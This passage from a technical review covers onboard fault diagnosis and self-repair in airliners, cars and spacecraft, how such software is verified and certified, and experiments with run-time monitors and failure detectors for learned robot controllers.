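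The European project RECONFIGURE studied self-repair for airliners from 2013 to 2016. Airbus aircraft normally turn the pilot's inputs into commands using a set of rules called the normal control law. They already respond to serious faults by switching to simpler laws that engineers designed in advance. These are safe, but they provide fewer protections and give the pilots more work. RECONFIGURE tried to keep the normal functions available when airspeed and angle-of-attack readings were lost, ice formed on the wings or a control surface failed.

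Deimos Space's *Project Final Report* (2016) describes more than 65,000 simulations. One design from each of seven teams was then tested with pilots in an Airbus flight simulator. Most performed well on the faults they were designed for. Some did worse in tests based on real incidents, but their developers then corrected the designs. Sudden wind changes were particularly difficult, and only a few designs handled all the sensor faults. Airbus considered some of the methods too complex.

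By the end of the project, its designs had reached technology readiness level 4, while CORDIS puts the ADDSAFE designs at level 5 or 6. Deimos Space, which led both projects, acknowledges that a certified system was still a long way off. The ADDSAFE designs only had to detect a fault, after which a standby actuator could take over in the usual way. A new control law changes how the whole aircraft flies, so engineers have to test it in many more situations.

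When RECONFIGURE began, CORDIS gave three reasons why airliners still used control laws designed in advance. The alternatives were immature, researchers knew too little about how they would interact with diagnosis software, and there was no adequate way to clear them for flight. The second reason applies to any self-repairing system, because a diagnosis that is late or slightly wrong might be harmless on a maintenance screen but dangerous in a controller that acts on it immediately.

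Self-repair is in routine service if it includes switching to a control law designed in advance. If the US Navy's F/A-18E/F Super Hornet loses a stabilator, a prepared response uses the remaining control surfaces to compensate. But there is no good evidence that any airliner in routine service works out a new control law during flight. Deimos Space and Zolghadri both describe large obstacles to this, though they wrote about ten years ago and can't rule out a later introduction.

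### Emissions law and diagnosis in cars

Emissions law gave carmakers a reason to install diagnosis software that their customers might not have paid for. A worn catalytic converter can increase pollution considerably while the car still drives well, so the benefit of finding the fault goes mostly to other people. California first required onboard diagnostics on 1988 models. Much stricter rules, known as OBD II, took full effect with 1996 models, when federal rules also required such systems on new cars nationwide.

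OBD II requires a car to monitor the parts that affect its emissions, including the catalytic converter, the fuel system and the exhaust oxygen sensors. The software must also detect misfires and fuel vapour leaks. For many faults, it must respond before emissions exceed a set multiple of the legal standard, often 1.5 times.

Cars have no sensor that directly measures the condition of the catalytic converter, so the software infers it. A healthy converter stores and releases oxygen, which smooths out variations in the exhaust's oxygen level. An oxygen sensor behind the converter should therefore give a steadier reading than one in front of it. If the two readings start to vary in the same way, the converter has probably worn out. The software detects misfires by a similar comparison between the crankshaft's actual and expected speeds, since the crankshaft slows slightly when a cylinder fails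 to fire.

The software usually responds by turning on a warning light and storing a code for a mechanic. For most faults, it waits until it has found the problem on two separate drives, which reduces false alarms. Waiting does little harm because it only means slightly higher emissions for another day. The mechanic may still have to find the cause, since a leak in the exhaust can produce the same readings as a worn converter.

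Other faults need an immediate response from the car. Console and colleagues cite an estimate from the early 2000s that about 75% of the software in a car's control units detected and responded to problems. Engineers wrote most of this software by hand, using tables of possible failures. Carmakers also sold many variants built from the same parts, so a library of reusable models had a clearer benefit for them than for a spacecraft project.

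The European project Vehicle Model Based Diagnosis, which ran from 1996 to 1999, compiled a diagnostic model of a fuel injection system into a decision tree. Engineers can build such a tree from a table that pairs sensor readings with faults. They can fill in the table by simulating each fault and recording the readings, or by giving the diagnostic engine different readings and recording its diagnoses. If each sensor has only a few possible values and timing doesn't matter, the table can include every combination of readings.

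The tree can be small partly because many faults require the same response. In one of Console and colleagues' examples, eight fault situations require only four actions. Two of the actions each cover three situations, and the tree doesn't have to distinguish between situations that share an action.

Workshops were an easier market for model-based diagnosis because their computers have more memory than onboard ones and can wait for a mechanic to take another measurement. Most of the automotive applications that Console and colleagues knew of ran on workshop computers. The fuel injection work was an experiment, so it doesn't show that carmakers adopted automatically generated trees in production.

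When a car does respond to a fault by itself, it usually limits what the driver can do. Limp-home mode, a common example, reduces engine power but lets the driver reach a workshop. Dowdeswell, Sinha and MacDonell (2020) cover such strategies in *Finding faults*, a review of 127 studies of fault diagnosis in aerospace, cars and industry. They find that models and learned methods are both still widely used, especially in combination, and note that sufficiently complete models take a lot of work to build. Because the review covers published studies, it is a better guide to what researchers have tried than to what carmakers have installed.

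### False alarms on the F-35

The F-35 fighter program adopted onboard diagnosis on a large scale before the technology worked well. Lockheed Martin designed the aircraft to monitor components throughout its systems and send the results to maintenance crews. In principle, crews could then order parts before the aircraft landed and skip routine inspections of healthy equipment.

In the mid-2010s, the Pentagon's operational test office reported an average of less than one flight hour between false alarms, against a requirement of 50 hours. A typical flight could therefore produce at least one false alarm, and crews had to check alarms before relying on them. This extra work reduced the savings that had justified the system.

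These figures describe early versions and may not reflect the aircraft's performance today. They also count alarms sent to maintenance crews, not wrong actions by the flight controls, so the false alarms posed much less direct danger than the same number of wrong control actions would have. False alarms still take up technicians' time. If checking one takes a technician half an hour, a fleet that flies 100,000 hours a year with one false alarm per flight hour would need 50,000 hours of technician work a year just to check them.

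The breadth of the system probably contributed to the problem. If each of 1,000 monitors raised one false alarm per 1,000 flight hours, the aircraft would average one every hour. To meet the requirement of 50 hours between false alarms, each monitor could average only one every 50,000 hours. A monitor for a single fault on a few control surfaces could raise false alarms much more often and still meet that requirement.

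### Conditions for adoption

The systems that entered service had several advantages over Livingstone 2 on EO-1, which monitored equipment on only one satellite.

| System | Faults covered | Vehicles that share the software | Reason to adopt | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus oscillation monitor | One type | Hundreds | Lighter structure | Switch to second actuator | In service |
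| OBD II | Faults that raise emissions | Millions | Legal duty | Warning light and stored code | In service |
| F-35 diagnostics | Faults throughout the aircraft | More than 1,000 | Cheaper maintenance | Work for maintenance crews | In service, with many false alarms |
| RECONFIGURE | Sensor faults, ice and lost control surfaces | Potentially thousands | Less work for pilots | New or adjusted control law | Simulator tests |
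| Livingstone 2 on EO-1 | 15 fault modes | One | Technology experiment | Report to the ground | Flight experiment |

Aircraft and car makers can spread the cost of developing diagnosis over far more than the 84 machines it needed to justify its cost in Hulse and colleagues' example. But the F-35 also has a large fleet, so fleet size alone doesn't make diagnosis successful. Airbus and the carmakers could concentrate on a few well-understood faults, while the F-35's designers tried to cover the whole aircraft.

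Good sensors helped too. Airbus aircraft already measure the position of each control surface in order to control it, and OBD II led carmakers to add an oxygen sensor behind the catalytic converter. Livingstone, by contrast, often had too few sensors to narrow the possible faults to one diagnosis.

OBD II directly requires carmakers to detect certain faults. Aviation rules instead require Airbus to make sure that faults do not place unexpectedly high loads on the aircraft, which it can do with a stronger structure, better detection or both. Better detection is valuable because it allows a lighter structure, which saves weight on every flight even if the fault never occurs. A spacecraft's diagnosis software usually has no such benefit, because it saves time only after something fails.

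These advantages tend to occur together, so a few cases can't show which mattered most. RECONFIGURE is the most useful comparison because it shared many of the oscillation monitor's advantages, including Airbus's models, test equipment and potential fleet. It differed mainly in covering harder faults and giving the software more authority over the aircraft. Its slower progress suggests that better diagnosis engines would not have been enough for self-repair, because manufacturers also needed a way to show that the software's responses were safe.

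## Verification and certification

Engineers have to check four parts of diagnostic software before it may command a repair: the engine, the model, the thresholds that turn sensor readings into values such as low or nominal, and the recovery action. An error in any of these can cause a wrong command, and a check that works well for one part may not detect errors in the others.

| Part | What engineers must show | How they can check it | What they can still miss |
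|---|---|---|---|
| Engine | It finds the right candidates for any valid model, within its time and memory | Code review, tests, searches through simulated faults | Errors in rarely used functions |
| Model | It matches the machine and contains no contradictions | Model checking, review by hardware engineers, comparison with real equipment | Faults and connections that nobody thought of |
| Thresholds | Healthy readings fall into the right category despite noise and delays | Replaying recorded data, simulations with continuous values | Conditions absent from the recordings |
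| Recovery action | It works from every state the diagnosis allows, and a wrong diagnosis does limited harm | Tests on hardware or a detailed simulator, checks of stored settings | Defects like Hitomi's thruster settings |

### Searching through fault scenarios

The engine should be the easiest part to trust, because many projects can share it. In *From Livingstone to SMV*, Pecheur and Simmons compare it to a compiler. C programmers do not verify their compiler again for each project, and Livingstone's users could similarly leave verifying the engine to its designers. Pecheur and Simmons expected most errors to be in the models.

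NASA's Ames Research Center later built a tool called Livingstone PathFinder, which tests the engine and the model together. Lindsey and Pecheur explain in *Simulation-Based Verification of Autonomous Controllers via Livingstone PathFinder* how it runs the real diagnosis engine, Livingstone, against a simulated machine. A script lists the commands and faults to combine. PathFinder sends each command to both the simulator and Livingstone, but it injects faults only into the simulator. It then passes the simulated sensor readings to Livingstone and compares the diagnosis with the injected fault. Afterwards it returns to an earlier point and tries a different continuation, which avoids repeating each sequence from the start.

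Lindsey and Pecheur applied PathFinder to the X-34 propulsion model, which had 535 components and about 10⁵⁵ possible states. Scenarios based on the X-34 team's tests, one without a fault and 29 with failures, covered 89 states. A broader script covered 10,216 states in a little over three hours, still a negligible share of the total.

The number of errors depended heavily on what counted as one. Under the stricter definition, which required at least one of Livingstone's candidates to match the injected faults exactly, the broader search produced 9,621 errors. Lindsey and Pecheur classed all but 137 of these as trivial. For example, a valve that sticks in its current position causes no symptoms until it is commanded to move.

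The looser definition required only that some candidate contain no faults other than the injected ones. By this definition there were five errors, all non-trivial. But an engine that never reported a fault would always pass, so the test detects wrong diagnoses but not missed ones. Neither count gives an error rate for flight, because the script did not combine faults in realistic proportions.

In one of the five errors, a helium valve stayed open after a command to close. Livingstone diagnosed either a fault in the switch that reports the valve's position or an unknown fault in the valve. Specialists fixed the error by adjusting the failure probabilities in the model. Those probabilities had also caused the wrong ranking of the pressure regulators in an earlier X-34 test.

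PathFinder also exposed an error in the engine. When Livingstone returned to a saved state, it did not restore all of its internal data, and its later diagnoses were wrong. The developers had added the restore function to support PathFinder, so the error may never have affected a diagnosis outside the tests. It is still a reason not to treat the engine as finished, because each new function can introduce errors.

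The simulator in these tests was a second copy of Livingstone with the same model. In *Simulation-Based Verification of Livingstone Applications*, Lindsey and Pecheur note that this arrangement can reveal errors in the engine, a shortage of sensors or a search that stops too early, but not differences between the model and the real machine, which they consider a major issue. It also cannot test the thresholds between values such as low and nominal, because the two copies exchange only those values and not numerical readings such as voltages.

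### Checking the model

Pecheur and Simmons wrote a program that translates Livingstone models into the language of SMV, a model checker. SMV can then check that no command would put a component in two modes at once, that every mode is reachable, and that the machine can recover from a failure. SMV found several minor bugs in the Deep Space One models that extensive ordinary testing had missed.

Model size was not a serious obstacle, because SMV works with logical descriptions of whole sets of states instead of visiting states one by one. NASA engineers used it on a model of a plant that would make rocket fuel from the Martian atmosphere. Pecheur's *Verification of Intelligent Control Software* reports that SMV took less than a minute when the model had 10¹⁷ states, and that an enhanced version took minutes when the model had grown to about 10⁵⁵. The model suited this method because the plant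 could reach any state within three steps. Other spacecraft models can be harder, and *Model checking of spacecraft operational designs* (Chrszon, Maurer et al., 2025) still describes limited scalability as a barrier to wider use of model checking.

The researchers used SMV to check only Livingstone's model and assumed that the engine was correct. Pecheur (2001) explains that a complete check would have to include Livingstone's memory of past states, and each remembered state would multiply the number of states to check by another 10⁵⁵. Even a model that passes may describe the machine wrongly, so engineers still have to compare it with the hardware.

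Model checking can also show whether a machine has enough sensors to diagnose a particular fault. Pecheur describes a method that runs two copies of a model, which receive the same commands and must produce the same readings. The model checker looks for a case in which only one copy has the fault. If such a case exists, no diagnosis engine could recognise the fault from those readings. The check took seconds on large models of space vehicles. On EO-1, a stuck cover and a failed cover sensor produced the same candidates. This method could have revealed that kind of ambiguity while designers could still add a sensor.

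### Verified rules or onboard reasoning

Engineers can get some of these benefits without putting a diagnosis engine on board. Dawn's engineers checked their scripted fault protection with a model checker. *Formal Validation of Fault Management Design Solutions* applies model checking and simulated faults to part of the fault protection on SMAP, a NASA satellite that measures soil moisture.

Bensana, Pucel and Seguin (2014), of the French aerospace research centre ONERA, compare the two approaches in *Improving FDIR of Spacecraft Systems with Advanced Tools and Concepts*. With the satellite maker Astrium, they verified conventional fault protection for a thermal control system. They modelled the architecture, control software and physical parts in separate tools to keep the calculations manageable. With Thales Alenia Space, they checked an attitude control system, first without faults and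 then with them. The models were hard to write, but the work helped find and correct design problems.

They also built a model-based fault protection module, which worked when they tested it in demonstration flight software from the French space agency. The module stored the conditions for each recovery action as a decision diagram, a compact logical structure that doesn't need heap memory. It would therefore have avoided one of Livingstone 2's problems with Boeing's coding rules for the X-37.

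A second experiment connected four diagnosis engines, including Livingstone, to a flight software simulator. The connections worked, but Bensana and colleagues found it hard to decide how detailed the models should be. Without a list of possible recovery actions, they could not tell how precise a diagnosis needed to be.

They describe the effort in words, without giving hours or costs. Both approaches required difficult modelling. Model-based reasoning also needed complex algorithms and a separate module, which could lengthen development but made the software easier to maintain and validate. For a project with a limited budget, verifying the conventional rules is the safer investment, because it can improve the design even if the project never flies a diagnosis engine.

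### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

Aviation authorities expect a failure that could destroy an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. If software runs for a given number of hours without failing, engineers can be 95% confident that its hourly failure rate is below three divided by that number. To show a rate below one failure per billion hours, they would need three billion failure-free hours, which would take about 340 years with 1,000 copies running day and night.

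Butler and Finelli (1993) examine possible ways around this problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. One way is to correct each error that testing reveals, measure how quickly the failure rate falls, and extrapolate. In one experiment, a program's probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first correction to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 corrections to reach the required level, and testers would have to wait about 340,000 years for the last of those errors to appear.

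Another approach is to have separate teams write several versions of the software and take a majority vote of their outputs. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, any two versions would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. But if they failed together once in 10 million hours, 100 years of testing would probably not reveal it. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than independence would predict.

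Butler and Finelli allow an exception for software that rarely has to produce an answer and that testers can run much faster than real time. If the software receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls from over a million years to 1.3 years. They warn that slow systems usually need longer for each test, and that someone also has to check the answers.

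A diagnosis engine partly fits this exception, because it has to choose a repair only when it diagnoses a failure. At PathFinder's 2004 speed, engineers could run three million tests in about six weeks, counting each state as one test. If all succeeded, they could be 95% confident that fewer than one fault in a million leads to a wrong repair. The simulator would have to match the machine, and the simulated faults would have to occur in realistic proportions. The tests would also leave out false positives, which can occur whenever the engine is processing readings.

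One solution is to give the software less authority. If the worst effect of a wrong diagnosis is much more work for the pilots, aviation guidance accepts about one failure per 100,000 flight hours. Engineers could show that the software meets this limit by flying it for 300,000 hours without a failure, which 100 airliners would do in about a year. The easier test favours software that advises people over software that sends commands.

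Narrow functions are also easier to verify, since engineers can analyse a small program directly and rely less on testing. Keijzer and colleagues could prove that their method detects certain oscillations because it looks for one kind of fault in one kind of actuator. No comparable proof exists for an engine that searches through combinations of faults across a whole spacecraft.

### Aviation rules

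The US standards body RTCA published DO-178C, the main standard for airliner software, in 2011, and it was still in use in October 2026. The standard has five levels, from A for software whose failure could be catastrophic to E for software with no effect on safety. Higher levels require more evidence, such as tests linked to each requirement and checks by people who did not write the code, but no level requires developers to prove a failure rate.

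Partitioning lets programs with different assurance levels share a computer by protecting each program's memory, which the X-37's operating system could not do, and limiting its processing time. Without partitioning, every program on the computer must meet the level of the most critical one. When partitioning is used, the mechanism that separates the programs must meet that level too. An advisory diagnosis engine in its own partition could therefore be assigned a low level, but if it can command a repair, its level depends on the harm a wrong repair could do.

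DO-178C also allows a function to have a lower software level if a separate monitor watches it. The monitor must meet the level appropriate to the hazard, and a single fault must not disable both the monitor and the function.

DO-178C might allow developers to verify an engine once and then change its model. It lets them verify data files that control a program's behaviour separately from the program, provided that they can verify all the behaviour that results from the data. This is practical for a table of thresholds but much harder for a Livingstone model, because the engine can combine the model's parts in more ways than anyone can test.

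Neural networks need different rules, because engineers can't trace each of a network's numerical settings to a requirement. The aviation standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have been working on such rules, named ARP6983 and ED-324, since 2019. Their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes a draft that covers only networks trained in advance on labelled examples. The first edition excludes learning during operation and any software above level C, the level at which a failure would be serious but not life-threatening for most people on board.

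These limits may still permit a learned controller with a monitor. SAE's guidelines for aircraft systems allow one of two independent parts to be at level C if the other is at level A, even when the failure of both would be catastrophic. A learned controller at level C might therefore be acceptable alongside a conventional monitor and fallback at level A. But the draft also restricts how designers can build learned parts into a larger system, so approval would depend on the final text and the regulator.

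The committee had planned to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE lists ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. The first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments. A second edition is to cover more techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error.

ASTM F3269 covers run-time assurance, in which a trusted monitor and fallback bound the behaviour of a function that engineers cannot fully verify. The original 2017 edition applied only to uncrewed aircraft, while the 2021 edition applies to aircraft in general. The standard places its strictest demands on the monitor, the switch and the fallback. The guarded function can be learned, but the standard is voluntary and a regulator still has to accept it for a particular aircraft.

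The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed general requirements for trustworthy AI, covering systems that assist or cooperate with people. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the public comment period closed in March 2026 and EASA had yet to publish its responses. A second proposal will adapt the requirements to particular areas of aviation.

EASA's technical guidance goes further, and in June 2026 EASA (2026) released a third issue of its concept paper for comment that adds reinforcement learning and operations with no person present. In September, EASA (2026) still called this issue a proposal. Earlier issues called for monitoring whether an AI system is operating within its intended conditions, and assumed that its training had ended before approval. The third issue may keep that assumption, since developers can train a controller by reinforcement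 learning in simulation and then freeze its parameters before approval.

### Spacecraft and cars

No regulator certifies the fault protection of an uncrewed spacecraft the way aviation authorities certify an airliner's software. In Europe, the customer usually writes standards from the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS) into the contract and then reviews the evidence of compliance. The ECSS operability standard defines two levels of autonomy for handling failures, neither of which rules out a diagnosis engine. At the first level, the spacecraft puts itself in a safe state. At the second, it also resumes normal operations without help.

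European satellites usually resume work by themselves only after simple faults. Chanthery and colleagues describe five levels of fault. At the lowest two, a device detects its own fault, and either the device or the onboard computer corrects it. The satellite goes into safe mode at the other three, which include conflicting attitude sensors, software failures and a dangerously low battery. Chanthery and colleagues put their diagnosis plans into onboard control procedures, which are scripts that satellites can already run and engineers can inspect before use.

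In December 2024, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, a voluntary specification that helps developers build a safety argument for AI in road vehicles. It covers training data, design measures such as monitors and fallbacks, and checks after the vehicle enters service. Developers have to reassess safety when they change a trained model, which makes continuous learning on the road difficult to justify.

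Driverless cars will also face binding rules. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for them on 24 June 2026. The regulation, number 185, covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Its drafters were still changing the fallback and data recording requirements in the final version. UN vehicle regulations normally take effect at least six months after adoption, so this one was not yet in force in October.

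The forum also worked on a companion text for countries that use a different UN agreement. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises this text, which requires manufacturers to manage safety systematically, test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and report on the vehicles' performance after release. They must also present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system can drive safely. A car that kept learning on the road would gradually diverge from the one covered by that evidence.

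### Whether certification blocks adoption

Regulators have accepted some diagnosis software and required other kinds. Airbus has obtained certification for model-based monitors that switch actuators without pilot input. Emissions rules require diagnosis in cars, and European rules require vibration monitoring on large helicopters that fly offshore. A UN regulation in force since 2021 requires cars with automated lane keeping to detect their own failures and stop safely if the driver does not take over.

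Certification is also a poor explanation for Livingstone's limited use on spacecraft, because NASA could have adopted it after its own reviews, without an outside regulator's approval. The Deep Space One and X-37 teams still found verification expensive, but that cost is part of the net value that Kurien and Moreno considered.

The evidence that certification is an obstacle is stronger for software that works out new responses during flight. RECONFIGURE's new control laws had no accepted route to approval, and the draft ED-324 would exclude a controller that keeps learning. The systems that regulators accepted had short lists of faults and responses that engineers could test in advance.

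A list of approved systems can also understate the obstacle, because manufacturers may abandon a design long before they apply for approval. Such decisions rarely become public. In one public case, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory kept its familiar rules instead of adopting state machines, although no regulator required this choice.

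## Experiments with monitors for learned controllers

A learned controller can fail even when all its hardware works, for instance when a robot arm has to handle a towel crumpled in a way its training examples did not cover. A diagnosis engine would find no faulty part, and switching to a spare copy of the controller would repeat the mistake.

Most of the recent experiments on this problem use robot arms whose controllers learned from recordings of people doing a task. Many of these controllers are vision-language-action models (VLAs), large networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) cites success rates of 80–90% for VLAs on familiar tasks but 30–60% on new ones.

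A monitor can check whether the fallback could still keep the machine safe, or it can estimate whether the controller is about to fail. The check requires a precise definition of safety. Nobody can write one for a task like folding a towel, so most of the robot experiments rely on estimates.

### Run-time assurance step by step

Run-time assurance, which ASTM F3269 describes for aircraft, starts with a safe set, which contains every state the engineers will allow the machine to be in. For a delivery robot, it might include every position in which the robot isn't touching a wall. But a robot driving at full speed toward a wall half a metre away can't avoid hitting it. The monitor therefore uses a smaller set of recoverable states, from which the fallback can keep the machine inside the safe set.

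At each step, the monitor predicts where the learned controller's next command would lead. In state x, it lets command u through only if

f(x, u) ∈ R

where f predicts the next state and R is the set of recoverable states. Otherwise the fallback takes over while it still can.

At its top speed of 4 metres per second, the robot needs 4 metres to stop if the fallback slows it at 2 metres per second squared. If the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds and the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, the robot can travel another 1.2 metres before it starts to slow, so the monitor has to switch to the fallback when the wall is 5.2 metres away.

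Handing control back requires a wider margin, perhaps 8 metres, so that control doesn't switch back and forth at the boundary. Even then, a controller that keeps steering toward the same wall will keep being overridden, and the robot will stay safe but make no progress.

Like safe mode, this method works without knowing why something went wrong, but it can fail when its prediction is wrong. If the floor is wet and the brakes slow the robot in the example at only 1 metre per second squared, it hits the wall at about 2.8 metres per second.

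Choosing a fallback may also take time. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) addressed this with AESOP, a system in which a fast check flags unusual scenes and a slower language model then chooses among several fallbacks, such as different landing places for a drone. While the language model is working, the motion planner keeps all the fallbacks within reach.

### Written rules for a satellite's AI

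Written rules are better suited to satellites than to towels, because engineers know how much power and heat a satellite's hardware can take. In *Glass Box at Orbit*, Barma, Sanneboyina and Yadav (2026) propose a rule checker for small satellites that run AI software while out of contact with the ground. Each command from the AI must satisfy six rules before it reaches the hardware.

The power rule requires solar generation to exceed the load by at least 0.5 watts. Other rules require a battery charge above 20%, a temperature between −20 and 70 °C, and a collision probability below one in 10,000. The remaining two limit the rate of memory errors from radiation and the network's uncertainty about its output. If a command breaks a rule, the checker either blocks it or substitutes a safe default and reports the problem, depending on how serious the violation is. Seven more rules cover sequences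 of events, including one that keeps the satellite in safe mode until its recovery is confirmed.

Barma and colleagues' only evidence for their checker is one worked example, which contains a mistake. They did not test the checker on a satellite or report any simulation trials. In the example, the satellite generates 4.20 watts and uses 3.70, and its AI requests another 0.52 watts to analyse a wildfire image. This would break the power rule, so the checker postpones the job by six minutes, supposedly until the satellite is back in sunlight. But the satellite enters the Earth's shadow in three minutes, and at its altitude of 550 km it would stay there for about half an hour, so the postponed job would run on the battery alone.

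Every command, however harmless, would also break the power rule when the spacecraft is in shadow, because solar generation is then zero. A reviewer can find this error with simple arithmetic, which is an advantage of short written rules over a neural network. But someone still has to look for it, preferably by running the rules through a whole simulated orbit.

Barma and colleagues also prove that checking time depends on the number of rules, not on the size of the network. The proof doesn't count the time spent measuring the network's uncertainty, which requires running the network 20 times.

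### Signs that a controller is failing

Where engineers can't write down a safe set, they look for signs of trouble in the controller or its surroundings, such as an unfamiliar input. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) trains detectors on successful runs only. The best detector learns to turn the images and joint positions from those runs into random noise of a standard size. Unfamiliar inputs produce larger outputs, so the output's size serves as a failure score.

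An unfamiliar scene may be harmless, though, such as one with a spatula next to the towel. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) therefore adds a vision-language model, a network that can answer questions about images, to discard anomalies that don't threaten the task.

Another sign is inconsistency between the controller's consecutive plans. Robots of this kind plan several movements ahead, carry out the first few and then plan again, so consecutive plans overlap. Sentinel, a monitor that Agia, Sinha and colleagues introduced in 2024, samples many plans at each step and measures how much the overlapping parts differ. When Xu and colleagues reproduced this check with 256 samples, it took 1.45 seconds per step, compared with about 0.04 seconds for their own detector. The check also usually raised the alarm only after an average successful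 run would have finished.

Gu and colleagues detect failures from the controller's internal features, the numbers its network computes as it turns an image into a movement. A small second network, trained on successful and failed runs, converts these features into a failure score in less than a millisecond per step. In plots of the features, failing runs from different tasks fall in the same region, which suggests that the detector could work on tasks it has never seen.

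Sentinel also used a vision-language model to assess from video whether the task was progressing. Such a model can detect when a robot is smoothly doing the wrong thing, but it is slow. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) includes, for comparison, a similar monitor that receives only one video frame per second.

Residuals against a physical model show whether the robot moved as commanded. A jammed joint or an unexpected collision produces a large residual, but the residual stays near zero if the arm moves precisely to the wrong cup. Residuals are therefore poor at detecting bad decisions, but unlike the other signs, they can help distinguish a bad decision from a hardware fault.

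### Setting the threshold

Engineers have to decide how high a failure score can go before the monitor raises an alarm. Many of these experiments use conformal prediction, which sets the threshold from past successes. The controller completes n successful runs, and the engineers record the highest score in each. To limit false alarms to a share α of successful runs, they sort the n scores from lowest to highest and use the one in position

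k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up.

The surgical robot experiment used 19 runs and an α of 5%, so k is 19 and the threshold is the highest of the 19 scores. A new successful run causes a false alarm only if it scores higher than all of them. If it resembles the earlier runs, each of the 20 is equally likely to have the highest score, so the chance of a false alarm is one in 20. Xu and colleagues and Gu and colleagues vary the threshold during the run, because a score that is normal while the robot grasps an object may be abnormal while it waits.

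The guarantee covers only false alarms, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. The guarantee also holds only on average over the sets of calibration runs that the engineers might have collected. With 19 runs, there is a 38% chance that the true false-alarm rate is above 5%, and a 14% chance that it is above 10%, even if nothing about the robot's work changes.

In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to close both gaps with VLA-TuG, a monitor that also reads internal features. It looks for a threshold that, with 90% confidence, keeps false alarms below one limit and the share of failures detected in time above another. If the calibration data can't support both limits, it returns no threshold. In 14 repetitions of a simulated experiment, this happened 4 to 7 times,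 depending on the limits. Whenever it did return a threshold, both limits held on familiar tasks. An ordinary conformal threshold met its false-alarm target in 57–71% of the repetitions, which is roughly consistent with the conformal guarantee because that guarantee covers only the average false-alarm rate.

The more serious problem is the assumption, called exchangeability, that new runs resemble the calibration runs. On tasks the monitor had not seen, the ordinary threshold met its target in at most 21% of repetitions. VLA-TuG did better, meeting its false-alarm limit in 40–86% of the cases where it returned a threshold, but the limit was no longer guaranteed.

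Other experiments found the same weakness. Xu and colleagues calibrated their detectors on a robot folding a flat towel, then gave it a crumpled one with a spatula nearby. Some detectors flagged nearly every successful run. Recalibrating on successful runs from the new setting helped, but a robot has no such runs when it first meets a new setting. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) ran simulations with a monitor modelled on Gu and colleagues'. Its target false alarm rate was 5%, but its actual rate was 26.5%.

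*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) reports more encouraging results, because its scores for successful runs look similar on familiar and new tasks. Similar-looking curves are weaker evidence than a measured false-alarm rate, but they suggest that some scores may transfer better than others.

### How well the monitors detect failures

Xu and colleagues tested their detectors on four simulated tasks and two real ones, folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. Gu and colleagues used two simulators and 13 real tasks, with 30 successes and 30 failures for each. Podolinsky and colleagues used 228 simulated tasks and eight real ones. *RESCUE* (2026) and *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026), both entirely simulated, also looked at what happens after an alarm.

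| Study | Runs | Detection | False alarms | Timing | After an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 2,000 simulated, 50 real | Balanced accuracy of about 76% simulated, 74% real | Counted in balanced accuracy | Before an average successful run ends | No intervention |
| Gu and colleagues | Simulated runs and 780 real ones | On new simulated tasks, a failed run outscores a successful one 78% of the time | Depends on threshold | Often early in the run | No intervention |
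| Podolinsky and colleagues | 3,180 in total | 39–48% of failures on new simulated tasks, 26% on new real ones | Average over rates from 0 to 40% | Before the failure | A few demonstrations |
| *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* | 2,772 recorded | 80% of failures | 2.0% | First alarm 11–22% into the time limit, in separate live runs | Recovery attempt |
| Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, progress monitor | 481 | 88% of failures | 7.3% | Step 133 of 220 on average | Calculated cost of a restart |

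Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures that a detector flags and the share of successes that it leaves alone. Guessing gives 50%. A detector with 76% that makes both kinds of error at the same rate misses about a quarter of the failures and interrupts about a quarter of the successes. Xu and colleagues' figures are also averages of the best detector in each test, so engineers who had to choose one in advance would probably do worse.

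The share of alarms that are genuine also depends on how common failures are. Half of Gu and colleagues' real runs were failures, as were 320 of the 400 runs in the surgical robot experiment. *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* uses a more realistic mix, with 135 failures in 2,772 runs. At the stricter threshold, about two-thirds of the alarms would be genuine. A looser threshold raises the detection rate to 96% and the false alarm rate to 6.1%, so fewer than half of the alarms would be genuine.

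Counting late warnings as successes can make a detector look better than it is. Podolinsky and colleagues count an alarm only if it comes by the time the mistake becomes obvious. They average their scores over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. Random alarms would score at most about 20% on this measure, so the 26% on real robots is only slightly better than chance. A language model labelled the failure times from video, which adds some uncertainty. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) proposes a stricter standard, measuring warning time from the point at which the failure becomes unavoidable.

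Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues found that differences in run length can also make a monitor's score misleadingly good. All 262 failed runs in their simulations lasted until the time limit, so they were longer than the successful ones. A detector that only counted steps separated the two groups perfectly. When the researchers compared runs over the same early period, their progress monitor's score fell from 0.98 to 0.64, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

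### Acting on an alarm

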